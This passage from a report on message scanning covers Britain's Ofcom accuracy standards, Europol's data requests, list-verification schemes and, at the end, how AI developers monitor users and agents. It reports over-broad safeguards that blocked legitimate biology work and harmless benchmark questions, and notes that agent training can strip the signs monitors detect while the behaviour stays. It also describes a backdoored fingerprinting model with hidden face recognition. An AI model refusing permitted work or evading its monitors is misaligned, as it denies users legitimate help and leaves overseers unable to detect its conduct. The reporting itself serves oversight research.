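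The third mechanism is a demand for equal treatment. Once the law protects one group of victims, others can reasonably ask why it doesn't protect them. The prediction about intimate images is an example, and part of it has come true. Ofcom has drafted guidance on image matching for intimate image abuse, although its codes are not allowed to recommend automated scanning of private messages. Many victims would presumably welcome this guidance. An extension can be good policy even if people call it scope creep.

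### Can a matcher search for anything?

Fingerprint matching supports the technical claim because the software compares strings of digits without any information about what the listed pictures show. In 2019, Facebook released algorithms for detecting both child exploitation and terrorism imagery, according to a news report cited by Abelson and colleagues. In *SoK*, a review of research on moderating encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) noted that companies or researchers had also used or proposed fingerprint matching for misinformation and suspicious web links.

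However, a list finds only copies of particular pictures, so a government could not use one to identify everyone who had criticised the president in their own words. Scheffler and Mayer expected significant international pressure to censor or track specific political memes, which a list can find because people pass on the same image. Finding a whole category of content would require a classifier trained on examples of that category.

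The hidden face-recognition function that Jain and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 partly removes this limit. Their altered fingerprinting model identified the chosen person 67% of the time, including in pictures that were on no list, and still detected illegal images as well as before. It did not recognise other people's faces, so a test for general face recognition would not have revealed the extra function.

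The researchers assumed that whoever supplied the software could also see the pictures it flagged, which they thought realistic because a law might require all flagged images to be sent to a public authority. Under Apple's abandoned plan, an outside supplier would have learned nothing, because Apple's reviewers would have looked at the matches first. This kind of misuse would therefore be much harder if one organisation controlled the software and a different one had access to the results.

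### The terrorism list

The clearest case of spread is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) database, which technology companies use to share fingerprints of terrorist and violent extremist content. GIFCT (2025) says it brings together the technology industry, governments, civil society and academics. GIFCT (2026) reports that its members added about 123,500 fingerprints in 2025 and that a record seven companies joined that year.

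Management of the database has also changed. GIFCT began as a consortium of member companies, and GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had taken over managing the database. It has since considered what the database should cover. In *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, GIFCT said it was looking for better tools because it wanted a more varied membership and because extremist activity online had changed. A later working group reviewed the criteria for adding material, and in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

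Scanning for terrorist content may be harder to confine than scanning for child abuse images. Almost nobody can lawfully possess an image of child abuse, whatever their reason. But footage of an attack may be propaganda in one post and news in another, and both copies have the same fingerprint. Whoever maintains the list of prohibited material has to decide which groups and which kinds of material count as terrorist, and revise those decisions as groups change.

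The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows that companies readily adapt a method for detecting child abuse images to extremist content. It doesn't show that other material will be added to a list of child abuse images, because GIFCT keeps a separate list under its own name. Critics can see that this list exists and argue about its criteria. They couldn't object if someone secretly added extremist videos to a child-protection list.

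### Can governments compel what companies have built?

Britain's Online Safety Act has covered both child abuse and terrorism since Parliament passed it, so the inclusion of terrorism isn't scope creep. The terrorism power applies only to public content. But a short amendment could remove that restriction, and ministers could argue that the law already allowed scanning of private messages for another serious crime, child abuse.

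Ofcom's power to order a company to develop or find detection technology may also let it avoid some of the Act's safeguards. *Consultation response form*, a submission by legal scholars on Ofcom's draft guidance, points out that the Act does not require Ofcom to consider privacy, free expression or less intrusive methods before giving such an order, although Ofcom said it expected to do so. Once the company had the technology, Ofcom might order the company to use it. On one reading of the Act, Ofcom could give this second order without a new report from an independent expert.

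This is the most specific form of the legal claim. It resembles Volokh's example of the gun register because the first order creates something that makes the second easier to give. The claim is untested because no such order is publicly known.

The same scholars predicted that scanning would also spread from one company to the next. If Ofcom ordered one messaging app to scan but not its closest rival, it would appear to be interfering in the market. Ofcom would then be under pressure to treat both alike, and the easiest way might be to order both to scan. Many more people would then be scanned, though still for the same material.

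Apple's nudity warnings for children show how a voluntary feature can become a government demand. When the British government demanded nudity filters on children's phones in 2026, similar software was already running on millions of devices, so the companies could hardly argue that it couldn't be built. A company that builds a detector for its own reasons should expect governments to notice it, although the British government might have made the same demand anyway and has not yet passed a law.

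The European Commission's proposal also began broad, covering known images, new images and grooming. Eighteen months earlier, a resolution on encryption by the EU's member governments had named terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse, as Abelson and colleagues noted, but the Commission confined its proposal to child abuse. Governments evidently had other uses in mind for access to encrypted messages, but they had not managed to write them into the scanning law.

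### What Europol asked for

The best evidence that officials wanted to expand scanning beyond its first purpose comes from the minutes of a meeting between Europol and the Commission, which journalists obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023), in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*, reported that Europol had asked for unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce. Europol also wanted to use the detection technology for other crimes. According to Computer Weekly, the minutes include the line "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement."

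Europol wanted no limits on how it could use the data, according to *The Data Trap*, IJ4EU's page about the investigation. Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services* reported that the agency also hoped to train its own AI models on the data and wanted an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

The Commission's draft already planned to house the new EU Centre, which was to filter companies' reports, in the same offices as Europol. The two bodies would have given each other "the fullest possible access" to relevant information, as the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom pointed out in *Europol is going to collect a massive collection of porn* (2022). The group argued that this would leave little separation between the Centre and Europol.

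Europol made its requests while the law was still a draft, before any company had received an order to scan. The requests support one part of the political claim, that a powerful organisation wanted the second step and saw the first as a way to get it. But they don't show that lawmakers would agree, and four years later the permanent law still hasn't passed. The public record is also incomplete. In a case that the European Ombudsman (2025) closed that November, Europol had released parts of several documents about its exchanges with the Commission and withheld others, citing public security among its reasons.

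The request for data also illustrates a kind of scope creep that nobody could detect by inspecting the scanner. Police could use the scanner's reports, including mistaken ones, for unrelated purposes even if its list contained only child abuse images and its software worked exactly as described. Only rules on who receives the reports and how long they may keep them would prevent this.

### Where scanning stayed on target or shrank

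NCMEC, the American clearing house, began assembling fingerprints of child abuse images in the early 2000s, according to Scheffler and Mayer. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began assembling its own in 2015, and its *All-time hash data* states that a person views and grades every image before its fingerprint joins the list. There is no well-known case of a government using either list to find something other than child abuse. Levy and Robinson thought it unlikely that technology companies, which help fund some of the charities, would manipulate the lists, and had seen no evidence of it over the years.

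This record is evidence that expansion is not inevitable, but secrecy makes that evidence weaker. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains that NCMEC shares its list in confidence, so outsiders cannot check it for other material.

On the other hand, moderators at many competing companies look at the matching pictures. If photos of protesters had regularly turned up among them, somebody would probably have noticed and complained. So the record is fairly good evidence about scanning on company servers, where the companies review the matches, but much weaker evidence about a system in which phones report straight to a government agency.

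Familiarity with scanning has not reduced resistance in Europe, although the political claim also predicts that it will. By autumn 2025, companies had been scanning messages under the EU's temporary exception for four years, yet the proposal for compulsory scanning was becoming narrower. The Japan Times reported that the version then before the member governments covered only images and links, not text, and required a decision by an independent judicial or administrative authority. The governments then dropped compulsory scanning, and the exception the EU revived in 2026 excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

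The exception has nevertheless grown in duration, as a temporary measure from 2021 will now run until 2028. A small renewal attracts less opposition than a permanent law would, which is another of Volokh's mechanisms. Supporters would reply that the EU renewed the exception only because negotiations on a replacement had dragged on.

### Levy and Robinson's case for safeguards

In 2022, Levy and Robinson accepted that a government might coerce the people who maintain a list of images to scan for, and that a regulator with wider duties might use such a list "legally but covertly" to look for terrorism images. They argued that engineers could prevent this kind of expansion with fairly simple tools.

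Their scheme needs the world's child-protection organisations to agree on a single list, which did not exist when they wrote. It then has three parts:

1. The organisations publish a short code that represents the exact state of the list.
2. Software ties every search to that code, so a search fails if anyone has altered the list.
3. An outside auditor inspects the images and confirms that the published code represents only child abuse material.

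One way to produce the code is with a Merkle tree. A computer calculates a cryptographic hash for each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, called the root, remains. If anyone adds, removes or changes an entry, the root changes. Two people can compare roots to confirm that they have the same list of nine million entries, without either seeing the entries.

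*Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) raises a common objection, that operators could silently expand the list of prohibited content. Levy and Robinson's proposal addresses this because an operator who added entries would either break the searches or have to publish a new code, and the auditor would have to approve the additions. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that the law currently prevents outsiders from auditing the images, but believed legislators could fix this relatively easily. They also conceded that the public would still have to trust the charities to some extent.

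Critics have two good replies. One is the hidden-function experiment by Jain and colleagues, which succeeded even though it assumed an audited list.

The other reply is that the scheme guards only against secret changes. Abelson and colleagues wrote that only policy decisions keep a scanner from searching for things that interest governments other than illegal abuse images, and that only the lack of a software update keeps it from scanning voice, text or video as well as still pictures. If a parliament voted to add extremist videos, the organisations would publish a new code, the auditor would certify the larger list, and every check would pass.

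Levy and Robinson's safeguards are still worth having because secret misuse is harder to oppose than open misuse. If a government has to announce any expansion of a scanner, opponents at least get a chance to stop it.

### What public verification can prove

Levy and Robinson's scheme relies on an auditor. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed methods that let members of the public check some facts themselves while the list stays secret. They described the methods as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs for private matching.

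The first method proves that outside groups have approved the list. It uses a threshold signature, a digital signature that a set of organisations can produce only if enough of them take part. For example, five child-protection groups in different countries could each hold part of the signing key, with any three able to sign. A phone could refuse any list without a valid signature, so a government that controlled one group could not get its own version accepted. Apple's two-government rule had a similar aim, but users would have depended on Apple and an auditor to confirm that the company had followed it.

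The signature proves only that the groups approved the list. All three could make the same mistake or give in to the same pressure. They might also sign without looking closely, especially if each receives thousands of new entries a week.

The second method proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. For example, if a campaign group worries that the government is tracking its poster, the operator can prove that the poster is absent without revealing any entries. This is strong evidence about that poster but gives no information about pictures nobody has asked about, and people may not know which pictures a government is looking for.

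The third method ensures that users eventually find out if one of their innocent pictures produced a match. The notice comes too late to prevent the loss of privacy, but it can expose misuse that the other methods miss. If the model had a hidden face-recognition function, the child-protection groups would still properly approve its list, and the operator could truthfully prove that any given protest photo was absent. But if ordinary holiday pictures of one politician kept producing matches, the notices might reveal the pattern.

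Scheffler and Mayer describe another method, by Bartusek and co-authors, that lets everyone verify that a list contains no more than a set number of entries. This would prevent mass additions, but someone could still replace a few old entries with new targets. The operator would also have to keep raising the limit as curators found more abuse images.

All these methods apply to lists. A classifier has no entries to sign or to prove absent, so the methods would not show what a detector of new images or grooming had learned to find. They also cannot fully establish that a phone is running the software its maker describes. Scheffler and colleagues wrote that technology alone cannot completely settle whether people can trust the list or the way a company implements the system.

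Few designers have tried to solve these problems. Scheffler and Mayer found 82 research papers proposing systems in which users had to trust a promise or secret information held by the server. Only about half mentioned a need for transparency, and four made a concrete proposal for it. Scheffler and Mayer declined to endorse any design and thought systems that disclose users' content did not yet offer enough assurance for deployment.

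### Limits that a legislature cannot easily remove

Cryptography can reveal that a scanning system has been expanded to new targets, but only law can forbid the expansion. The simplest legal limit is a statute that names the permitted targets, as Britain's does. An operator who searched for anything else would exceed the power Parliament granted, and a company could challenge an order that went too far. But a later parliament can amend the statute, and it will be most tempted to do so after a terrorist attack or a notorious crime, when few politicians want to defend the old limit.

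An independent organization that keeps the list of images to scan for adds some protection, because it can refuse improper requests and resign or complain if a government insists. A charity that works only on child abuse also has no reason of its own to collect political images. Its independence protects less against a new law, because the government can appoint another body to keep a second list.

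A constitutional right that courts enforce is harder to remove. Volokh argued that such rights can both prevent extreme regulation and make modest regulation easier to pass. Someone who would accept matching for known abuse images, but fears that it will lead to scanning for political material, has a reason to vote against both. If that person could rely on the courts to block political scanning, they could safely support matching for abuse images.

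The argument works only if people trust the courts and know roughly what limits the courts will set. People in Britain don't have much certainty about those limits. The legal scholars who answered Ofcom's consultation pointed out that the government told the House of Lords it had no intention of weakening encryption, but the Act doesn't settle whether scanning messages before they are encrypted would count as weakening it.

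## Can anyone check that an approved scanner is accurate?

A developer can measure a scanner's errors on pictures that people have already sorted into illegal and innocent. Measuring them on private messages is much harder, because nobody is supposed to read the messages to check the scanner's results. Britain has nevertheless published minimum accuracy standards that a scanner must meet before Ofcom can order a company to use it. Ofcom recommended an approach in which assessors grade the developer's evidence and do not run the scanner themselves.

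### How many pictures does a test need?

A tester measures a scanner's false positive rate by running it on innocent pictures and counting how many it flags. A small test can't show that the rate is very low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the scanner flags none of *n* innocent pictures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *n* reaches about 3 ÷ *p*. So a tester who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million needs about three million innocent pictures and no wrong flags. A clean result on 10,000 pictures rules out only rates above about three in 10,000. At that rate, a service that scanned a billion innocent pictures would wrongly flag about 300,000 of them.

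Innocent pictures are easy to collect, so a company can run tests of this size. Apple's trial used 100 million. But the industry often quotes a rate of one false positive in a trillion for hash matching, and testing that directly would take about three trillion pictures. Vera Wilde wrote in Internet Policy Review that the one-in-a-trillion figure has no published methodology. She cited a researcher, Steinebach, who thinks it may be part evaluation and part mathematical derivation. A derivation can be sound, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing its assumptions, such as how independently the parts of a fingerprint vary.

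Without a method, readers also can't tell whether the number means one false match per trillion photos or one per trillion comparisons. A scanner compares each photo with every fingerprint on its list, and NCMEC alone has shared more than nine million. If the rate is per photo, a service that scans a billion photos will almost certainly see no false matches. If it is per comparison, the same service should expect about 9,000, because each photo has about nine million chances to match by accident.

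Independent researchers can't settle whether a scanner is accurate without access to the real list, so they test it against substitute lists built from ordinary pictures. These tests show well enough whether a fingerprint survives cropping or compression. They are less reliable on false matches, which depend on how closely people's photos resemble the listed pictures. Different faces can share a NeuralHash surprisingly often, so a substitute list made up mostly of landscapes could make the scanner look safer than it is.

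### Novel material and the missing answer sheet

Wilde's main argument is that nobody can establish beforehand, "even in principle", how accurate a classifier is at detecting new abuse images. When a scanner matches known material, she wrote, testers can compare its decisions with the right answers because analysts have confirmed what each listed image shows. They cannot do this for new material because nobody has seen it yet, and she concluded that better models or more reviewers would not change this.

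She supported the argument with a statistical result that I. J. Good published in 1953, drawing on work with Alan Turing. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 insects, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The chance that the next insect belongs to an unseen species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. But the biologist can't tell from the catch what the unseen species look like. The estimate also assumes that the insect population stays the same, whereas criminals change their behaviour to avoid detection.

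Developers can partly check a scanner's accuracy by holding back some confirmed images from training and using them as a test. They can choose these images by date to imitate the real task. For example, a developer might train a classifier on images that police found before 2026 and test it on 1,000 images that police first found in 2026. Those images are new to the classifier, but people have reviewed them, so the developer knows the correct answers. If the classifier flags 900, its detection rate for images of that kind is 90%, give or take about two percentage points.

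The developer can also estimate the false positive rate before launch by running the classifier on innocent pictures. After launch, reviewers can check the flagged items and work out the scanner's precision. Wilde's conclusion is too strong, because developers can estimate in advance the error that most threatens innocent people. The estimate is imperfect because family photos of naked toddlers are among the most likely to cause false alarms, and few parents would donate them to a test collection.

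Her argument is much stronger for the images a classifier misses. The 1,000 test images all come from cases that somebody discovered, and careful offenders may produce different ones. Reviewing a sample of unflagged messages hardly helps. In the earlier example of a billion items, a scanner that finds 90% of the illegal ones leaves 100 of them among almost a billion others. A reviewer who checked a million random unflagged items would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one. Reviewers could concentrate on items that scored just below the threshold, but they would still overlook any illegal image that the classifier scored as harmless.

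Wilde also objected to how the European Commission's 2022 proposal handles reliability. The proposal would set tighter conditions for more intrusive searches, such as shorter detection orders for grooming than for known images. But none of those conditions depends on whether anyone can establish the error rate, and a single sentence about reliability covers all three kinds of detection. She wants the law to separate known from novel material and to require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys a detector for novel material. That rule would be sensible even if her claim of impossibility goes too far.

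In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom's new rules, which still need Parliament's approval, would require large platforms to look for novel abuse images only in content that users share publicly, Martin reported. Reviewers can check samples of public posts without opening anyone's private messages.

### How the British standards work

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft accuracy standards that the regulator sent to the government in May. They cover technology that detects terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The final text may differ in detail from the draft, which was subject to the government's approval. Ofcom knew of no other regulator that had tried to set such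 standards.

The draft has four principles, which cover 16 objectives:

| Principle | Weight | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Measured performance, including the false positive rate; good training and test data; reproducible results; comparison with expert human judgement |
| Fairness | 30% | Work to find and reduce bias; careful data processing; decisions that Ofcom and client companies can understand |
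| Robustness | 30% | Secure development; steady performance over time; recovery from failures; reliable operation across services, devices and levels of demand; defences against attacks |
| Maintainability | 10% | Management of risks and updates; quality assurance and monitoring; rules for keeping and deleting data; use of customers' feedback |

For each objective, the developer answers a set of questions and supplies evidence. An assessor from Ofcom, or from a body it appoints, gives each answer one of three grades. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, and evidence with notable limitations earns 1. An answer gets nothing if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The assessor then converts the points into a score out of 100:

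score = 100 × points earned ÷ (5 × number of questions)

The same formula gives the score for a whole principle, using all the questions that belong to it. To win approval, a scanner needs at least:

- 80 for the objective on performance metrics
- 40 for each of the other 15 objectives
- 60 for each principle
- 60 overall, after the four principles have been weighted

The overall minimum has no effect, because a scanner that scores at least 60 on every principle can't have a weighted average below 60. The weights therefore never decide whether a scanner passes. In response to Ofcom's 2024 proposals, CELCIS, a centre for children's care and protection, suggested that a higher overall minimum could give people more confidence in approved technology. With an overall minimum of 70, for example, the weights would have affected which scanners pass.

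Some developers can also skip questions. Possessing abuse images is illegal, so a developer may have to let another organisation train or test its software on images the developer never sees. If the assessor accepts that the developer therefore has no evidence on human validation, bias or data processing, it leaves those questions out of the calculation. Such developers probably couldn't apply without this exemption, but it means a scanner could be approved without any evidence that its decisions agree with an expert's.

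### Passing with no evidence against evasion

Under the scoring system, a developer can make up for weak evidence in one area with strong evidence in another. Ofcom published illustrative questions for each objective and may change those questions before the scheme opens. Three of them cover safeguards against people getting round the scanner, the developer's response to new ways of altering content, and evidence from simulated attacks.

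Suppose a developer earns 5 points for its safeguards, 1 for its response to new alterations and none for simulated attacks. That is 6 points out of 15, or 40 out of 100, which is just enough. On a longer list of five questions, two grades of 5 and three of 0 would also give 40.

The developer would still need 60 of the 100 points available across the illustrative list's 20 robustness questions, but this isn't hard. With 6 points from the questions on threats, it needs another 54 of the 85 available elsewhere. Seven questions on secure development are worth 35 points in total, and four on recovering from failures are worth 20. A well-organised company could earn most of what it needs by documenting its access controls, backups and incident reports.

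The three questions on threats account for only 4.5% of the overall score, which is a serious weakness given how easily researchers have altered images to escape existing scanners. Good record-keeping matters, but it doesn't make a fingerprint harder to evade.

Ofcom set a higher pass mark for performance metrics, but a scanner could still pass with a grade of 1 on the most important question, which covers its overall performance. The illustrative list has five questions, so four top grades and a 1 would give 21 points out of 25, or 84%. At a grade of 1, the developer may have measured the false positive rate only in its own tests, on limited or unvaried data.

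In practice, a developer with such limited results would struggle to get top grades on the other four questions. For example, the top grade for difficult cases requires independent evaluations confirming that error rates fell. The scoring gives developers a reason to seek outside testing but doesn't require it for the main result.

### Why is there no limit on false positives?

The draft requires developers to measure the false positive rate but doesn't set a maximum. A scanner that wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent items could therefore earn a better grade than one that wrongly flags one in a million, if its developer tested it more thoroughly on larger and more varied collections.

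An assessor might still mark the first scanner down, because the developer has to use the results to show that the scanner suits its intended setting. But two assessors could reasonably disagree about what is suitable, and neither would have a figure to support their judgment.

Ofcom defended its "principles-based" approach by saying that the standards have to cover very different scanners. Some look for terrorism content, which often requires judging context, while others match known abuse images. When Ofcom approves a scanner, it also doesn't know which service might have to use it. It promised to consider the false positive rate again before ordering a particular company to use the scanner.

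This argument has some merit, because an error rate that would be intolerable in private messages might be acceptable on a public forum where illegal posts are more common. But Ofcom could have set different limits for different kinds of product and setting. Its 2024 proposals for independent testing included two ways of setting thresholds for groups of similar technologies, so it had already considered a similar approach.

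Graham Smith, who writes about internet law, criticised the same approach in a related set of rules. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025), he suggested that Ofcom described a proposed measure on platforms' detection tools as principles-based because the measure set out a process of evaluation without concrete parameters. He pointed out that human rights law requires legal duties that affect free expression to be clear and certain. The lack of concrete parameters would also make it difficult for a company or user to challenge an approved scanner, because the draft sets no maximum error rate.

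### The case for and against independent tests

In its December 2024 consultation, Ofcom proposed auditing the developer's evidence for every product. It also raised the possibility of a second stage, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would test the products that passed the audit. By May 2026 it had decided not to require independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

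Cost was one reason. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote, gave these estimates:

| Scheme | Set-up cost | Later cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing would have added roughly £1 million to £7.5 million to the set-up cost. That is a lot for a small regulatory scheme, but not for a policy that could lead to the scanning of millions of people's messages. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. With 40 applicants, even £7.5 million would come to less than £190,000 each.

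Ofcom's other reason, that testing might deter developers, is more persuasive. Accreditation is voluntary, so if few developers apply, Ofcom will have few products to choose from when it issues an order. Developers told PUBLIC that their interest would depend on commercial benefits, such as greater credibility. But Ofcom has also declined to offer that credibility. The Internet Watch Foundation wanted accreditation to work like a recognised safety mark, and Ofcom replied that accreditation would not mean Ofcom had approved or endorsed a product.

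Tests would also need abuse images, which few organisations can lawfully hold. PUBLIC found that people it consulted preferred to keep the images on the tester's own premises rather than in the cloud. Developers might already have used some of the available images to build their products. A scanner tends to do better on images its developers have worked with, so the tests could overstate its accuracy. Ofcom considered ways to reduce that risk when it planned the tests.

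Other fields have dealt with similar obstacles. NIST, the US standards agency, runs developers' face-recognition software on image collections that it controls. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation recommended that scheme as a model and praised how quickly it produced results. Face images are much easier to hold lawfully than abuse images, but a British tester would need abuse images only to measure how many of them a scanner finds. It could measure false positives using innocent pictures. For hash matching, it would also need a list of fingerprints of illegal images, but not the images themselves.

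Ofcom could therefore have tested false positives alone, at less legal risk. The test would have measured the error that the minimum standards are supposed to limit, though not how well a scanner finds abuse.

### Did the developer test it honestly?

Some respondents asked Ofcom to make developers use common test data. Videntifier, which makes hash-matching technology, suggested named industry databases or a standard test set. The National Crime Agency wanted test collections with a stated ratio of illegal to innocent content. It also thought testing every product on the same real abuse images could build trust.

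Ofcom rejected these suggestions for the audit. It wrote that even if it prescribed the data, it could not easily tell whether developers had run their tests honestly. A developer might process the pictures beforehand, or the results afterwards, to make its scanner look more accurate.

That is a good argument against relying on developers' tests, but Ofcom used it to defend an audit that relies on them. A developer that chooses its own test data has at least as much opportunity to make its product look good as one that uses a prescribed set. Most of the problem would be solved if an assessor ran the scanner on pictures the developer had never seen.

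The audit has some protection against dishonesty. Evidence that appears misleading gets no points, and a senior person has to sign the application, although Ofcom conceded that a signature doesn't guarantee accuracy. On several questions, only independently verified results can earn the top grade. A careful assessor would probably catch a developer whose documents contradict one another, but would find it harder to catch one that left out its worst results.

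People outside the process will have even less information. The draft requires developers to give their results to the assessor but doesn't require them to publish those results. Ofcom has to report each year on the technology it has accredited or is considering, which should at least reveal the products' names. Google warned that leaked information about detection methods could help people evade them, and that handing the assessments to a third party would increase this danger. That is a good reason to keep some technical details confidential, but a weaker one for withholding a false positive rate and a description of the test that produced it.

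### What happens when the scanner changes?

An approval is based on the scanner as it was when the developer submitted its evidence. Developers then retrain classifiers, fix faults and respond to new forms of evasion. PUBLIC discussed a proposal for approvals to last four years and questioned whether that was too long for technology that changes quickly and may perform worse over time.

It also described an approach that would tie each approval to a particular version. A significantly updated version would need a new approval before Ofcom could require it, while the old version would stay approved until its approval period ended. PUBLIC did not say what would count as a significant update. Cyacomb, another developer of detection technology, asked Ofcom for guidance on this, and Ofcom said it would consider how updates affect approval when it set up the scheme.

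Tying approval to a version could leave a known weakness in place. PUBLIC estimated that an assessment would take four to nine months. Suppose researchers publish a way to evade an approved scanner in January, and the developer fixes the scanner in February by changing its fingerprinting method. If that counts as a significant update, the fixed version might not be approved until November. Until then, Ofcom could order a company to use the faulty version but not the fixed one.

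If developers could make large changes without a new assessment, the approval would soon be poor evidence of how accurate the software on people's phones is. Retraining a classifier to catch more abuse images, for example, may also make it flag more family photos. A faster assessment for urgent repairs that repeats the main accuracy tests would reduce both the delay to repairs and the risk of outdated approvals. This would be easier if Ofcom had its own test collection, since it could run the old and new versions on the same pictures.

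Ofcom accredits a scanning product but not the database of known images that a company uses with it, so good test results don't protect against mistakes in the database. The database can also change much more often than the software. One respondent told Ofcom that external databases, including the GIFCT terrorism database, had contained wrongly classified material. Ofcom answered that it would consider this before issuing an order, and could require a company to use a particular database.

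### Encryption comes later

The standards measure accuracy "in the abstract", in Ofcom's words, and don't cover how a scanner would work on a particular service. Ofcom considers whether it would be safe to put the scanner into an end-to-end encrypted app later, when it decides whether to order a company to use it.

Many respondents wanted Ofcom to deal with encryption first. Through a campaign, the Open Rights Group asked Ofcom to score the risks that a scanner creates, such as damage to national security. Chayn, a charity, thought the scheme did too little to prevent new cybersecurity risks. The social network X argued that scanning for specific content always compromises end-to-end encryption, and that Ofcom therefore shouldn't accredit any technology for encrypted services. Others wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment.

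Ofcom replied that it can't judge these risks without knowing the service, the content and the product involved, so it would weigh them before issuing an order. It added that approving a product doesn't mean anyone will have to use it.

This is a fair answer on proportionality, because a scanner might be justified on a service with widespread abuse but not on one where abuse is rare. Cyacomb also preferred to separate a product's core abilities from how a company uses it, partly so that developers wouldn't need a new approval for every setting.

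But some risks come from the product itself, whichever app uses it. Respondents including the Internet Society warned that attackers might reconstruct pictures from their fingerprints, as researchers have done in rough form with PhotoDNA. An assessor could test for that weakness before approval and judge later how much it matters on a given service. X made a similar argument about other laws, saying that early scrutiny would let developers address problems before Ofcom was considering an order.

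The National Crime Agency raised a different objection to judging products in isolation. It suggested that Ofcom might need to assess the whole process, because companies often combine several tools that can affect each other's results. Scanning could be more accurate in a real service than in tests if a second tool removes the scanner's mistakes, or less accurate if the app compresses pictures before scanning them.

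A scanner's performance also varies with the phone it runs on. One respondent asked how Ofcom would treat a scanner that works less well on cheap or old models, which have less memory and processing power. The draft requires a scanner to work reliably on the devices its developer designed it for. But in the illustrative questions, evidence from only some of those devices still earns 1 point.

Ofcom may ask for independent compatibility tests before it orders a company to use a scanner. The tests are optional, but for some products they could be the first that anyone other than the developer has run. Ofcom took no position on whether any existing product would work on encrypted services, and acknowledged that suitable technology "may not currently exist".

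The first approval probably won't come soon. In February 2026, Ofcom told Parliament that it had issued no orders and that the scheme was not yet operating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months. If Ofcom began that work only when the government published the standards in September, and the first assessment takes four to nine months, the first product would be approved between July 2027 and August 2028.

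Even a good compatibility test would have to use prepared pictures and test accounts, because the tester couldn't read customers' messages. Once the scanner was running, the company could review the pictures the scanner flagged and count the mistakes. But to find out what the scanner had missed, someone would have to open private messages that it hadn't flagged.

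## Do AI developers' monitors have the same problems?

AI developers can usually read everything their monitors check, including the traffic that wasn't flagged, which makes the monitors easier to test and repair than a scanner on a phone. But the monitors still search for rare events, often without a reliable set of correct answers, and the company that runs them can quickly change what they look for. When developers train AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, the training can also remove the signs a monitor relies on without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

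Large developers monitor both the people who use their models and the agents working inside the company. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers enforcement against users' accounts separately from agent monitoring.

### How monitors check what people ask for

When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added classifiers that can stop the model from answering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as separate AI systems that look for requests in three areas:

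- cybersecurity, especially help with attacking computer systems
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model

If a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

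Anthropic also runs a monitor after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. The paper reports that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

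OpenAI uses a similar mixture for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which is also used to find known abuse images. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and users can appeal.

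### How often do the monitors flag harmless requests?

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct triggers as well as mistakes, so it is only a rough ceiling on the false positive rate. If almost all sessions are harmless, the safeguards wrongly interrupted at most about 5% of the harmless ones.

Users' experiences varied widely around this average. At launch, the safeguards rerouted most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biochemist encountered them every day, while a novelist might never have noticed them. Anthropic knew this and accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

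In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The safeguards still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to cure or to kill. If Anthropic considered all the blocks it removed unnecessary, then at most about 15% of the original blocks were correct by its later standard. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks stop anyone dangerous.

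The safeguards also disrupted independent tests of the model, which consist of harmless exam questions and practice tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted, about three times the maximum Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

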